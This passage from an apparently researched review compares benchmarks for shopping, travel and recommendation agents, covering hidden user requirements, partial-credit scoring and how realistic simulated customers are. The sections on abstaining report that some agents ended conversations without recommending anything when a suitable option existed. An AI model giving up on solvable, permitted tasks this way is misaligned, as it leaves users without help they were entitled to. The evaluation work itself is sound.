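The best agents succeeded in about 57% of single attempts but solved only 35% to 38% of the 60 tasks on all four attempts. Their pass^4 scores, from 0.350 to 0.383, differ by just two tasks (21 versus 23), and the margin of error is at least ten points either way, so the order of the top agents means little.

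Narasimhan and Narasimhan call the fall from 57% to 35% a "reliability cliff". The fall is steep, but it would be much steeper if the agents were equally unreliable on every task. An agent with a 57.1% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the task, would get all four right only about 11% of the time. DeepSeek's 35% means that it succeeded in all four attempts on 21 tasks, and in only about a third of its attempts on the other 39.

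The fall from volunteered to hidden requirements is larger and occurs in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 92% to 23%. The paper attributes such gaps purely to how the user reveals information, which goes a little too far, because the volunteered and hidden tasks also had different requirements. The later book test removed this doubt by keeping each request the same in all three versions, and scores still fell steeply.

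### Never committing and committing wrongly

The weaker agents failed in two ways. *Abstainers* ended the conversation without recommending anything, as Gemini did in two thirds of its attempts and GPT-5 mini and Qwen did in over 40%. *Wrong-committers* recommended films that broke a requirement or a rule. Qwen is the clearest example of this too, because it recommended a film in only 57% of attempts and skipped the streaming check in 21%, which is more than a third of its recommendations. An agent can therefore often fail in both ways, and making Qwen more willing to recommend films would probably produce more bad recommendations too.

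Even the stronger agents gave up too often. They recommended nothing in 20% to 23% of attempts, although only 8% of the tasks were impossible. At least one attempt in nine therefore ended without a recommendation even though a suitable film existed.

Narasimhan and Narasimhan link abstaining to low effort, since Qwen typically made 5 tool calls per task and Gemini 8, while the top agents made between 16 and 30. But GPT-5 mini made 19 and still abstained nearly half the time. The agents averaged between 0.3 and 1.8 turns of conversation before making a recommendation, which leaves little room for questions when most users are withholding information.

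### Poor questions, poor search or poor judgement

A τ-Rec score doesn't show which part of the task went wrong, though each kind of failure needs a different fix. If Ruth's assistant submits the Cedar, it gets a zero whatever the reason. It may never have asked about weight. It may have asked, but searched so badly that it never found the Alder or the Birch. Or it may have known her weight limit, found all three laptops and still picked the wrong one.

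One way to tell them apart is to read the logs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShopSimulator*, where agents shopped among products from the Chinese site Taobao. They found all three problems: agents repeated searches or left out key attributes, didn't check the products they opened carefully enough, and bought hastily after too little conversation. They also compared agents that received a complete request with agents that had to question a vague shopper. GPT-5's success rate was lower with the vague shopper (29%, against 41% with the complete request), but Claude 4 Sonnet's was higher (38%, against 30%). The conversational version allowed 40 actions instead of 30, which may have helped.

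A cleaner method is to change one thing at a time, as Narasimhan and Narasimhan did in the book test with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. When the user volunteered everything, GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly every task that had a solution. When it had to ask, it solved fewer than half, well behind three smaller open-weight models. In at least 40% of those attempts, it learned none of the facts that a question would have revealed. It succeeded in all 101 attempts where it learned every fact. The researchers then added a sentence to its instructions saying that the user might have unstated requirements and that it should ask about them first. Its success rate on these tasks rose by 59 points, and every agent reached at least 93%.

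So the agents failed there mostly because they didn't ask, which was easy to fix. But the test doesn't show that they ask good questions, because one broad question that names every field makes the user reveal all the available information.

Requirements that the user never states are harder to meet. In one task, the user wanted a science fiction book published by 2001 and declined to say more about the genre. The unstated requirement was that it be a young adult book. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 93 searches and proposed *I, Robot*, which the user rejected. It then submitted *Fahrenheit 451* without proposing it first, and failed. Across all the agents, in 78% of failures on solvable hidden tasks, the agent submitted a book it had never proposed to the user.

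To see how much better an agent could do, Narasimhan and Narasimhan wrote two simple programs. One asks about every field and then proposes the most popular matching books until the user accepts one. The other lists the requirements that the user might be hiding and, after each refusal, crosses out any that the refused book would have met. On one subset of solvable hidden tasks, the results were:

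| Who chooses the book | Success |
|---|---|
| Language models told to ask, and to propose a book before submitting it | 48% to 62% |
| Program that proposes popular books | 60% |
| Language models also told what refusals and declined questions mean | 71% to 83% |
| Program that eliminates possible requirements | 100% |

The programs rely on the simulated user's fixed phrases, so they would be useless with a real person. But they had the same catalogue and number of turns as the models, and their scores suggest that much of the remaining gap comes from how the models use refusals. The search tool mattered less, as filters for genre, language, country and year raised success by an average of 7 points over keyword search, and most of that gain came from one model.

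Hidden requirements also make it hard for agents to know when to give up. With the filters, every agent correctly abstained on impossible requests when the user had stated every requirement. The agents did so less than 5% of the time with a hidden requirement and the standard instructions, since they can't conclude from a run of refusals that the next book will fail too.

### Requirements in a profile or a purchase history

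*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides each shopper's requirements between the opening query, a saved profile that the agent has to open, and the answers to questions that it has to ask. Its 662 tasks are built on real Amazon products. In one, the shopper first asks for a wireless charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", meaning micro-USB. According to the profile, the charger should also be black and work with smartphones. If the agent's question contains a word such as "rating" or "stars", the shopper replies that the average rating must be at least 3.5.

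These scripted replies give every agent the same answer to the same question, but they missed 24 of the 651 well-aimed questions that the researchers checked. An agent can make up to 100 tool calls and must finish by recommending exactly one product. Unlike τ-Rec, the test does not let an agent abstain, even when abstaining would be justified.

Each task has about ten requirements, each labeled as coming from the query, the profile or the conversation, so failures can be traced to their source. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 57.1%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B the lowest, at 19.5%. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the query but only about 70% of those in the profile and 71% of those it had to ask for. Du and colleagues found that almost every model opened the profile, so the agents had the information about the profile requirements but failed to act on it. A single success rate would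 not distinguish this from failing to find the information.

An agent that can't ask the user questions has to rely on what the user did before. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform that combines videos, livestreams and a shop. The agent gets a search query, up to 60 days of the person's earlier activity, and the products the person looked at before buying, about 14 on average. It succeeds if its top-ranked product is the one the person bought.

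People's queries tend to get more specific as they shop. An early one might be "campus ootd" (outfit of the day) and a later one "oversized long-sleeve". GPT-5.2 picked the right product 26% of the time from early queries and 37% from later ones. Guessing would give about 7%. When the researchers replaced the other candidates with random products, GPT-5.2 scored 96% even with early queries, so most of the difficulty was in choosing between similar products that the person had seriously considered.

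The history barely helped the language models. With the early query, GPT-5.2 scored 24% without any history and 26% with 60 past records. UniSAR, a conventional recommender that Yang and colleagues trained on past searches and purchases, rose from 14% to 26%, so the records evidently contained useful clues that the language models did not use.

A purchase is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a list of their requirements. It depends partly on what the platform displayed and had in stock, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't show which of the other 13 products the buyer would have refused, so it can't separate dealbreakers from preferences.

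### Right choices without the right questions

An agent can also satisfy a requirement that it never discovered. In EComAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked only about 0.3 questions per task, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.4, yet it met 69% of the requirements that the shopper would reveal only if asked, almost as many as GPT-5.4. It must have met most of them without being told. For example, a charger that fits the rest of the description may well have good reviews, even if the agent never learned that the shopper wanted them.

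Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, count such cases separately. They call a success "earned" if the agent drew out everything the user had left unsaid and "inferred" if it did not. In their version of WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent that never asked questions succeeded 52.5% of the time, and the best agent that asked reached 58.0%. An agent simply told to ask had an earned rate of 19% and an inferred rate of 31%. Another that asked succeeded only 45.6% of the time, less than the agent that never did. Asking can backfire in this test because the users have limited patience and a question can prompt them to change their minds. In a customer-service test with the same rules, asking helped far more, and the best agent reached 71.6%, compared with 49.9% for the one that never asked.

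Test designers can make it harder to succeed by luck. In the book test, a user's unstated requirements rule out at least half of the books that meet every other requirement. A program that asked no questions and submitted the most popular book matching the opening request succeeded on under 7% of the solvable tasks in which the user held something back.

Conversely, an agent can find out a lot and still choose badly. In Qian and colleagues' travel test, Claude 4 Sonnet learned 34% of the users' preferences and GPT-4o learned 27%, but GPT-4o picked a suitable option more often (36% versus 32%). One possible reason is that agents lose track of what the user said. In *RealWorldShop*, a language-model judge rated shopping assistants from 0 to 2 on several skills. The assistants' questions scored 1.43 in ordinary sessions and 1.25 in sessions that the simulated user abandoned, while their scores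 for keeping track of the user's needs fell much further, from 0.98 to 0.23.

How many questions an assistant should ask remains open. The book test doesn't penalize a question that covers every field, but a real customer might find it tiresome. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the agent earns one point for identifying what the user meant, then loses some of it for every word it uses and for questions that don't help or that come after the answer is already clear. Under this scoring, two assistants that choose the same laptop for Ruth would get different scores if one had needed ten questions to find it.

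## Giving partial credit for near misses

A strict check gives the same zero to very different failures. If Ruth's agent buys a laptop that weighs 1.6 kg, 100 grams over her limit, it scores no better than if it had bought the 2.2 kg Cedar. The check also gives the same full mark to the dim Birch and the bright Alder, though Ruth would be happier with the Alder. Supporters of partial credit want a score that reflects how good an acceptable choice is and how close a failing one came to meeting the constraints.

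Scoring only success or failure can lose a lot of information. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had agents shop among 2.5 million products from the online marketplace Lazada, and reported both a strict success rate and a graded score for how closely the chosen products matched the right ones in title, price and features. On tasks with a coupon and a budget, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet had almost the same success rate, 24.4% and 24.0%, but Claude's failures came much closer to what the shopper had asked for, with a graded score of 72.2% compared with 43.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

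An early graded score for shopping agents is the reward that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, used in their simulated shop of 1.18 million Amazon products. An agent reads an instruction, searches the shop and buys something. Its reward is:

$$
r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}
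$$

The price term is 1 or 0. Options are choices on the product page, such as size or color. The factor in front lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product, because different kinds can share attributes and options. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost less than $90. A pair with hard soles that meets the other three requirements earns 3/4, as does a pair that costs $200 but meets the other three.

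The best WebShop agent in 2022 had an average reward of 62.4 out of 100 and met every requirement 28.7% of the time. Human experts averaged 82.1 and met every requirement 59.6% of the time. A simple program that pasted the instruction into the search box and bought the first result, without choosing a size or color, averaged 45.6 but met every requirement only 9.6% of the time. A graded score therefore needs a baseline for comparison, because an agent can earn nearly half the points with almost no skill. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan later listed the reward's faithfulness to human evaluation among WebShop's shortcomings in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*.

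### Four kinds of wish

WebShop's reward counts every requirement equally, and its users state everything at the start. *AcCoRD* uses the same shop for 100 of its tasks and travel bookings for another 100, but its simulated users have wishes that differ in how firm they are and in how the agent can learn about them. One shopper, for example, wants protein powder:

| Kind of wish | The shopper's example | How the agent learns of it | Credit |
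|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | dairy-free | by asking | 1 if met, 0 if not |
| Soft | non-GMO | by asking; the shopper admits to being flexible only if the agent has trouble | 1 if met, 0.4 if not |
| Unachievable | strawberry flavor, or vanilla if there is none | the shopper offers vanilla only after hearing that strawberry is unavailable | 1 if the powder is vanilla |
| Triggered | a single tub of 19 servings | the shopper brings it up only if the agent mentions that size | 1 if met, 0 if not |

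The designers pick at random which wishes are soft. In the travel tasks, an unmet soft wish earns between 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent never sees these numbers.

The designers create an unachievable wish by starting from a real product, such as a vanilla powder, and inventing a preference that the shop can't satisfy. A good agent discovers the problem, tells the user and asks what else would be acceptable. An agent that happened to buy vanilla without asking would get the same credit. The travel tasks guard against such luck by adding a decoy option that meets every other wish but doesn't match the user's fallback preference.

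Triggered wishes model things people don't know they want until they hear about them, much like the psychological theory that people construct preferences as they choose. A runner may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates until the agent describes a shoe that has them. The agent can't uncover these wishes with general questions, because the simulated user deflects them. If the agent never mentions the feature, the user never forms the wish, but the score still counts it as unmet.

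For a task with *n* wishes, where the purchase earns credit $r_i$ on wish *i*, the scores are:

$$
\text{outcome score} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i & \text{if the agent bought the right kind of product} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

$$
\text{perfect outcome} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the outcome score is 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The average outcome score covers only tasks the agent finished. A third measure, the task score, equals the outcome score for a finished task and zero for an unfinished one. When a trip needs several bookings, the test gives each booking a score and averages the results.

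### Buying the protein powder

The shopper in this task has recently switched to a plant-based diet because of lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity. Besides the four wishes in the table, the powder must be gluten-free and cost no more than $45, which makes six in all. Suppose that the agent finds four vanilla powders within the budget:

| The powder it buys | Dairy-free | Non-GMO | Gluten-free | Flavor | Size | Price | Outcome score | Perfect outcome |
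|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meets every wish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| is not non-GMO | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| comes in a larger tub | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| contains milk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |

The perfect-outcome rule fails all of the last three powders, although the shopper is willing to compromise on the second. It is stricter here than Decision Alignment, which would accept the second powder because being non-GMO is only a preference. The outcome score rates the second powder only 0.07 higher than the fourth. It gives the third and fourth the same score, even though a larger tub is a minor nuisance and milk could make this shopper ill.

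### Most wishes met, few users fully satisfied

Of the five models that *AcCoRD* tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. On the shopping tasks, it had an outcome score of 0.764 and a perfect outcome 25.7% of the time. When a prompt made it state before each step whether it was unsure what the user wanted, the figures were 0.762 and 29.1%. It finished 93% of the tasks with or without that prompt, so its task scores were a little lower, at about 0.71.

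An outcome score of 76% is consistent with only 26% perfect outcomes. The shopping tasks have about five wishes each. An agent that had a 76.4% chance of meeting each of five wishes, independently of the others, would meet all five 26% of the time.

A strict score depends heavily on how many wishes the designers write down. On the travel tasks, which have about eleven wishes each, Claude had a higher outcome score (0.81) than in the shop but a lower rate of perfect outcomes (21%). Whether Claude seems better at booking travel or at shopping therefore depends on which score is used.

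Partial credit also makes it possible to see which wishes cause the trouble. With the standard prompt, Claude scored as follows:

| Kind of wish | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.804 | 0.884 |
| Soft | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Unachievable | 0.817 | 0.614 |
| Triggered | 0.226 | 0.651 |

Scores for soft wishes are high partly because an agent earns partial credit even for those it fails to meet. If unmet soft wishes in the travel tasks earned 0.5 on average, the middle of their range, Claude must have met about 86% of all soft wishes, no better than its record on hard wishes.

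Triggered wishes were the hardest in the shop for every model, with scores between 0.09 and 0.30. Part of the difficulty came from the simulated shopper, which, in checks, failed to reveal a triggered wish 22% of the time after the agent had named the feature the shopper wanted. These scores are also less certain than the others because the 100 shopping tasks included only about 35 triggered wishes.

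Using a language model to mark the shopping tasks adds another complication. WebShop's text matching could fail a shirt in size "x-large" when the user had asked for "XL", so the newer test uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the purchase meets each wish. This means Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own purchases, but it also had the highest task score on travel, where marking follows fixed rules.

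### Acceptable or best

A score can also separate good choices from merely acceptable ones. In each of the 281 tasks in *COMPASS*, an agent plans a trip to a US national park. All of them need a hotel, about half also need a flight, and a quarter need a permit as well. The user has hard constraints and one stated goal, which is either to optimize a single measure, such as price, or to get as many wish-list features as possible. A program checks every combination in the database, discards those that break a constraint and ranks the rest by the user's goal. The test can then measure how often the agent's plan was *feasible* (it broke no constraint) and how often it was *optimal* (it ranked near the top of all feasible plans).

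The leading models produced feasible plans 70% to 90% of the time but optimal ones only 20% to 60% of the time. Averaged over five runs, Claude 4 Sonnet produced a feasible plan in 68% of tasks, a plan in the best fifth of feasible plans in 53%, and a plan in the best twentieth in 34%. So half of its feasible plans were close to the best available, but nearly a quarter were outside the best fifth.

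The agents' main problem was searching too little; they rarely made errors in using the booking tools. In one conversation, the user wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone any time in August 2025. GPT-5 guessed that midweek flights would be cheaper and checked dates across the whole month. Claude Sonnet 4 checked two dates, gave no reason for picking them, and then proposed hotel dates that didn't match the flight. Letting agents write code to run their searches raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans in the best tenth from 57% to 66%.

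*COMPASS* counts a task as a success only if the plan is optimal, a much stricter standard than Decision Alignment. However, the two tests give their agents different instructions. A CustomerSim shopper is allowed to settle for an acceptable product, but if a traveler asks for the cheapest trip, a plan that only fits the budget doesn't meet the request.

Qian and colleagues make a similar distinction in their travel test but combine the two levels in one number. For each part of a trip, such as the flight, the agent gets 1 point for the best option, which is the cheapest that meets every preference, 0.8 for another option that meets them all, and nothing for anything else. The three highest-scoring models did as follows when they could submit only one option:

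| Model | Chose the best option | Chose any correct option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 36.1% | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% | 32.8% | 0.317 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.0% | 31.8% | 0.307 |

GPT-4o ranks first because it chose a correct option most often, although Claude chose the best one more often. This order depends on giving a correct option that isn't the best a credit of 0.8. If that credit were less than about 0.57, Claude would rank first. The researchers made the value adjustable, and nothing about the travelers determines what it should be.

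When agents could submit several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score more than doubled, to 0.710, even though it uncovered fewer of the users' preferences (15%, down from 27%). It was evidently covering more possibilities, which would not help a traveler who needs one ticket.

### Scoring the whole order of preference

All of these tests score the choice an agent made from the options it found. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) instead scores an agent's *choice function*, the rule that determines what it would pick from any set of options.

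Their example is a person who wants to stay dry in the rain. An umbrella and a raincoat are equally good, a jacket is worse, and a laptop and keys are equally useless. An agent that only sorts these objects into suitable (the umbrella and raincoat) and unsuitable (the rest) will do well as long as a suitable one is available. But if it has to choose between the jacket and the keys, it has no reason to pick the jacket. A list of acceptable items has the same limitation, because it doesn't rank the items it leaves out.

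Their measure, *strict preference overlap*, looks at every pair of items where the user prefers one to the other, and ignores ties:

$$
\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{\text{strict preferences of the user that the agent does not share}}{\text{all strict preferences of the user}}
$$

Suppose Ruth likes the Alder best and the Birch second, and would be equally unhappy with the Cedar and the Elm. She then has five strict preferences: the Alder over each of the other three, and the Birch over the Cedar and the Elm. An agent that knows only which laptops are acceptable treats the Alder and the Birch as equal, so it shares four of the five, for an overlap of 0.8. An agent that ranks the laptops Alder, Cedar, Birch, Elm also shares four and gets 0.8. But if the Alder sold out, the first agent would buy the Birch and the second would buy the Cedar, which Ruth will not carry. The measure gives both mistakes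 the same weight because it doesn't distinguish dealbreakers from other preferences.

Karnysheva and colleagues applied partial-credit scoring to an in-car assistant that had to judge which of 40 objects mattered most in 23 situations, such as a drive to a park in the rain. They had GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, all models from 2023, compare the objects two at a time. The best method gave each object points for the comparisons it won. With GPT-4, this method had an overlap of 0.85, meaning it violated 15% of the user's strict preferences.

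Overlap doesn't penalize an agent for preferences the user lacks, and this method produced many. With GPT-4 it sorted the objects into more than 20 levels, while the user had fewer than four on average. Such an assistant might keep recommending the raincoat to a driver who would be just as happy with the umbrella. The researchers therefore used a second measure that also penalizes ranking one object above another when the user likes them equally. The method that did best on this measure sorted the objects into about two groups and had an overlap of at most 0.14. Which method is better depends on whether inventing a preference counts as a mistake.

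### The case for a strict verdict

Defenders of strict scoring object that an average may not show when a choice violates a dealbreaker. If Ruth's three wishes count equally, the Birch, the Cedar and the Elm each meet two of them and score 2/3, but she would accept only the Birch. On ShoppingBench's coupon and budget tasks, GPT-4.1 had a graded score of 72.8% but a success rate of 30.4%. The graded score doesn't include whether the whole basket fits the budget, so an over-budget basket can get full marks.

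The same problem occurs in other fields that use checklists. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. If every criterion has equal weight, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly says Paris. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) proposes a partial score for agents and adds an all-or-nothing score because many satisfied items can mask one fatal violation.

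Unequal weights would help, but someone has to choose them. *AcCoRD* treats a shopper as 40% satisfied with powder that lacks a non-GMO label, but no shopper supplied that figure. The list that Pruksachatkun and colleagues use needs no such numbers. Someone still has to judge which wishes are dealbreakers, but a yes-or-no decision is easier to dispute than a weight of 0.4.

The choice of scoring rule may matter less for ranking agents than this debate suggests. *Messier* (2026) rescored the same attempts at three agent benchmarks with strict and partial credit. Partial credit raised the average result on HarveyAI-Lab from 0.17% to 29.27%, yet the agents stayed in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.975 and 1 across the three benchmarks. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which studies checklists for grading language model output, found that changing the weights brought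 no consistent improvement and that the choice of criteria mattered more. Agents with similar scores can still change places, as GPT-4o and Claude would in the travel test. A ranking also doesn't show how often an agent gets everything right, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to let it spend money.

One compromise is to check the dealbreakers first and give partial credit only for the rest. *CAP* (2026), a test of agents that work across several websites, uses a rule called "gate-then-average". If any critical item fails, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the average of the non-critical items. For Ruth, the rule correctly gives the Cedar and the Elm zero. But it also gives the Birch zero, because the bright screen is her only non-critical wish and the Birch doesn't have it. Including the dealbreakers in the average after the gate would fix this, giving the Birch 2/3 and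 the Alder 1.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing PowerPoint slides, rejects this kind of gate because it can give zero to an attempt that made real progress. That makes sense for slides because a person can finish a half-edited one, but a wrong purchase can't be finished in this way. The Cedar will always be too heavy for Ruth to carry. Partial credit is still useful in training. Even when all eight shoppers buy the wrong product, a graded reward would give UserGRPO something to learn from, because the one that came closest would score highest. Qian and colleagues recommend their own test for training partly because it gives partial credit.

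A test can also keep the scores separate. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates travel plans on hard constraints, soft preferences, and how the trip would feel to the traveler. Four language models judge the last of these by going through the plan activity by activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.90 on hard constraints, 0.64 on preferences and 0.51 on how the trip would feel. Its average, which also includes a score for whether the plan could be carried out, was 0.73, yet 99% of its valid plans had some problem with pace, such as a crowded schedule or too little rest.

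## Comparing simulated decisions with those of real customers

Most of the scores described so far compare a choice with requirements written in advance. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), Liang Chen argues that this is the wrong comparison for a simulated customer. If developers use the simulator to predict how people will respond to a sales agent, it should do what people in the same position did, whether or not this fits a written persona.

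Simulated customers can follow their descriptions closely and still be unrealistic. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, took real technical-support chats from a telecoms company and had GPT-4o mini write a description of each customer based on the chat. GPT-4o mini then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the customers followed their descriptions. The real customers averaged 4.15, even though the descriptions came from their own chats. In conversations that GPT-4o mini generated, the customers averaged 4.82, but volunteers who compared conversations without knowing their origin found these the least realistic. The volunteers had trouble telling real conversations from those generated by a small Qwen model trained on real chats. Qwen's customers scored 4.12, almost the same as the real ones.

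GPT-4o mini had an advantage in the ratings because it wrote the descriptions, played the customers and rated them. A near-perfect persona rating, like the 4.89 that Gromada and colleagues' simulated phone buyers received, may be higher than a real customer would get.

### Continuing a real conversation

Under the alternative standard, which Chen calls *decision fidelity*, simulated customers should show interest, hesitate and refuse as often as real ones do, given the same conversation so far. Testing this requires people who had a real decision to make. Someone paid to play a customer who wants to book a flight can't lose interest in flying, because wanting the flight is part of the role.

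The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Payment records confirm that 793 of them paid. Chen cut the buyers' conversations off at the first payment, so that later messages about the service would not reveal who had bought it. The main comparison used 374 conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers, and had four steps:

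1. Pick up to three of the customer's messages, about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the conversation.
2. Give Claude the real conversation up to that point and a profile of the family, with details such as the child's age, job and income. Ask it to write the parent's next message.
3. Have a language model place both the real message and the simulated one on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
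4. Subtract the real message's number from the simulated one's, and average the results within each conversation.

In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting (0), and the simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering (3), so the difference is +3. If the simulator matched the parent's stage at the other two points, the conversation's average would be +1.

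The main result is the difference between the two groups:

$$
\Delta = \text{average bias for eventual non-buyers} - \text{average bias for eventual buyers}
$$

This design removes two possible sources of error. If the labelling model rates every message at a given point in a conversation one step too high, the error cancels out in the subtraction because it affects real and simulated messages equally. If the simulator overstates every customer's interest by the same amount, both groups' averages rise equally and Δ stays the same.

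### Too keen with people who never paid

The simulator was too keen by 0.40 of a step with eventual non-buyers and by 0.09 with eventual buyers, so Δ was about 0.30. It mostly replaced refusals with signs of interest:

| Stage of the message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

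It did not invent purchases. The share of non-buyers' messages at the deciding stage was 4.3% in both the real and the simulated versions.

The effect is statistically clear but modest, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the groups in standard deviations) of 0.38. If the biases follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-buyer's conversation would show more bias than a randomly chosen buyer's about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The result was similar when DeepSeek played the parents (d = 0.41) and when DeepSeek labelled the messages (d = 0.42).

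Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, but the results at each point in the conversation are less flattering:

| Point in the conversation | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0.05 |
| 60% | +0.43 | +0.28 | 0.15 |
| 90% | +0.50 | −0.20 | 0.71 |

The buyers' average of +0.09 is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The simulator overestimated buyers' interest in buying for most of the conversation and underestimated it near the end, when the real buyers were about to pay. Most of the difference between the groups also comes from the end of the conversation.

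The bias depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of the real messages were at the considering stage, compared with 75% of the simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who tested a sales agent on these simulated parents would therefore overestimate how much interest a pitch creates. Chen also says that pitching and pushing lose real customers, but these figures don't show that. Real parents were more likely to be considering the service after a pitch than after a neutral question, and hardly more likely to resist (12% compared with 11%).

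### Permission to lose interest

Chen tried an obvious remedy on 200 conversations, telling the simulator that real parents may be bored, impatient or unwilling to answer. The average bias over both groups fell from +0.24 to −0.04, so the new simulator would have passed a test based only on averages. But the simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10), and the simulated buyers had become too reluctant (−0.19). Δ was 0.29, almost the same as before.

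The instruction had made every simulated customer more resistant. This corrected most of the error for non-buyers, who really were losing interest, but added a new error for buyers, whose interest was not falling. Chen thought the model had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers lose interest.

It may be impossible to tell from the conversation alone whether a particular customer will pay. Two fathers could have identical profiles and have sent identical messages so far, even though one has privately decided not to pay and the other is close to agreeing. A simulator given only the profiles and messages has to treat them alike. Even if its overall refusal rate is exactly right, it will overestimate the first father's willingness to pay and underestimate the second's. The instructed simulator showed this pattern, with almost no bias overall but opposite errors in the two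 groups.

Even an ideal simulator would therefore have a Δ above zero unless the conversation revealed everything about the customer's intentions. Chen doesn't estimate how much of the 0.30 comes from this missing information. The first simulator's overall bias of +0.24 is stronger evidence of a fault, because missing information can't explain why its replies are too keen on average.

As a remedy, Chen suggests either training on real non-buyers' conversations or adding a separate model of the customer's willingness to buy. The separate model could supply the missing information by giving each simulated parent a private level of interest at the start. The developer would set these levels so that the right share of parents lost interest.

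Some developers already train simulators on recorded behaviour. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) fine-tuned a customer model on more than 8,000 sales dialogues because ordinary chatbots gave answers that were too long and formal, and sometimes took on the seller's role. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated users on real users' recorded actions, then tested whether each could pick out the items its human counterpart had interacted with. When half the films shown were ones the person had interacted with, the simulated users classified 82% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

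### What the matchmaking study leaves open

All of Chen's evidence comes from one service, where parents negotiate for their children and it is customary to refuse indirectly, for example by saying "busy". Simulators may do better or worse with customers who say no outright.

No person has checked the stage labels. The subtraction would not remove an error that depends on writing style, such as reading every curt message as resistance, because the real parents may have been more curt than the simulated ones. The similar result with DeepSeek as the labeller makes such an error less likely, though two language models could misread curt messages in the same way.

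The study also compares single replies, not whole conversations. The real parent sent another message at every point tested, so despite the paper's title, the test includes no cases of a customer walking away. It measures how often customers reply dismissively to the seller. Errors might build up if the simulator had to continue from its own earlier replies, but Chen did not test this. The parents didn't choose among several products either, so the study can't show whether a simulator would buy the same item as a real customer.

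### People who play customers

Other comparisons cover whole conversations, but with people who were only playing customers. Participants had the most freedom in *ConvApparel*, a clothes-shopping study at Google by Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026). In its 4,146 conversations, 897 paid participants used an AI recommender to look for items such as shoes or coats. They followed their own tastes but did not need the clothes. In a second round of data collection, described in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), participants were told to pretend they were shopping for themselves.

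About a fifth of the conversations in the first round were with a deliberately bad recommender, which misread requests and dwelt on trivia. Meshi and colleagues used it to test whether simulators respond to bad service as people do. They built one simulator from written instructions alone. Two others used the human conversations, one as examples in its prompt and the other as training data. When these two were given only conversations with the good recommender and then tested with the bad one, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The simulator with only written instructions adapted less realistically.

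That is evidence for learning from real behaviour, but it is weaker for decisions than for mood. People were clearly more frustrated with the bad recommender. They also accepted its recommendations about 11% less often, but this difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clearly established change in decisions for the simulators to reproduce.

Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a person had taken part in a conversation. It gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004, whichever simulator produced them. A much simpler program that used only single words and pairs of words told real from simulated conversations 92% of the time. A simulator could therefore fail this test because of its vocabulary, even if it accepted and rejected the right clothes.

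*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave participants less freedom. It assigned 451 people the roles that language models normally play in τ-bench, such as a customer who wants to return an order, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier for the agent than people did, partly because they volunteered more information and complained less.

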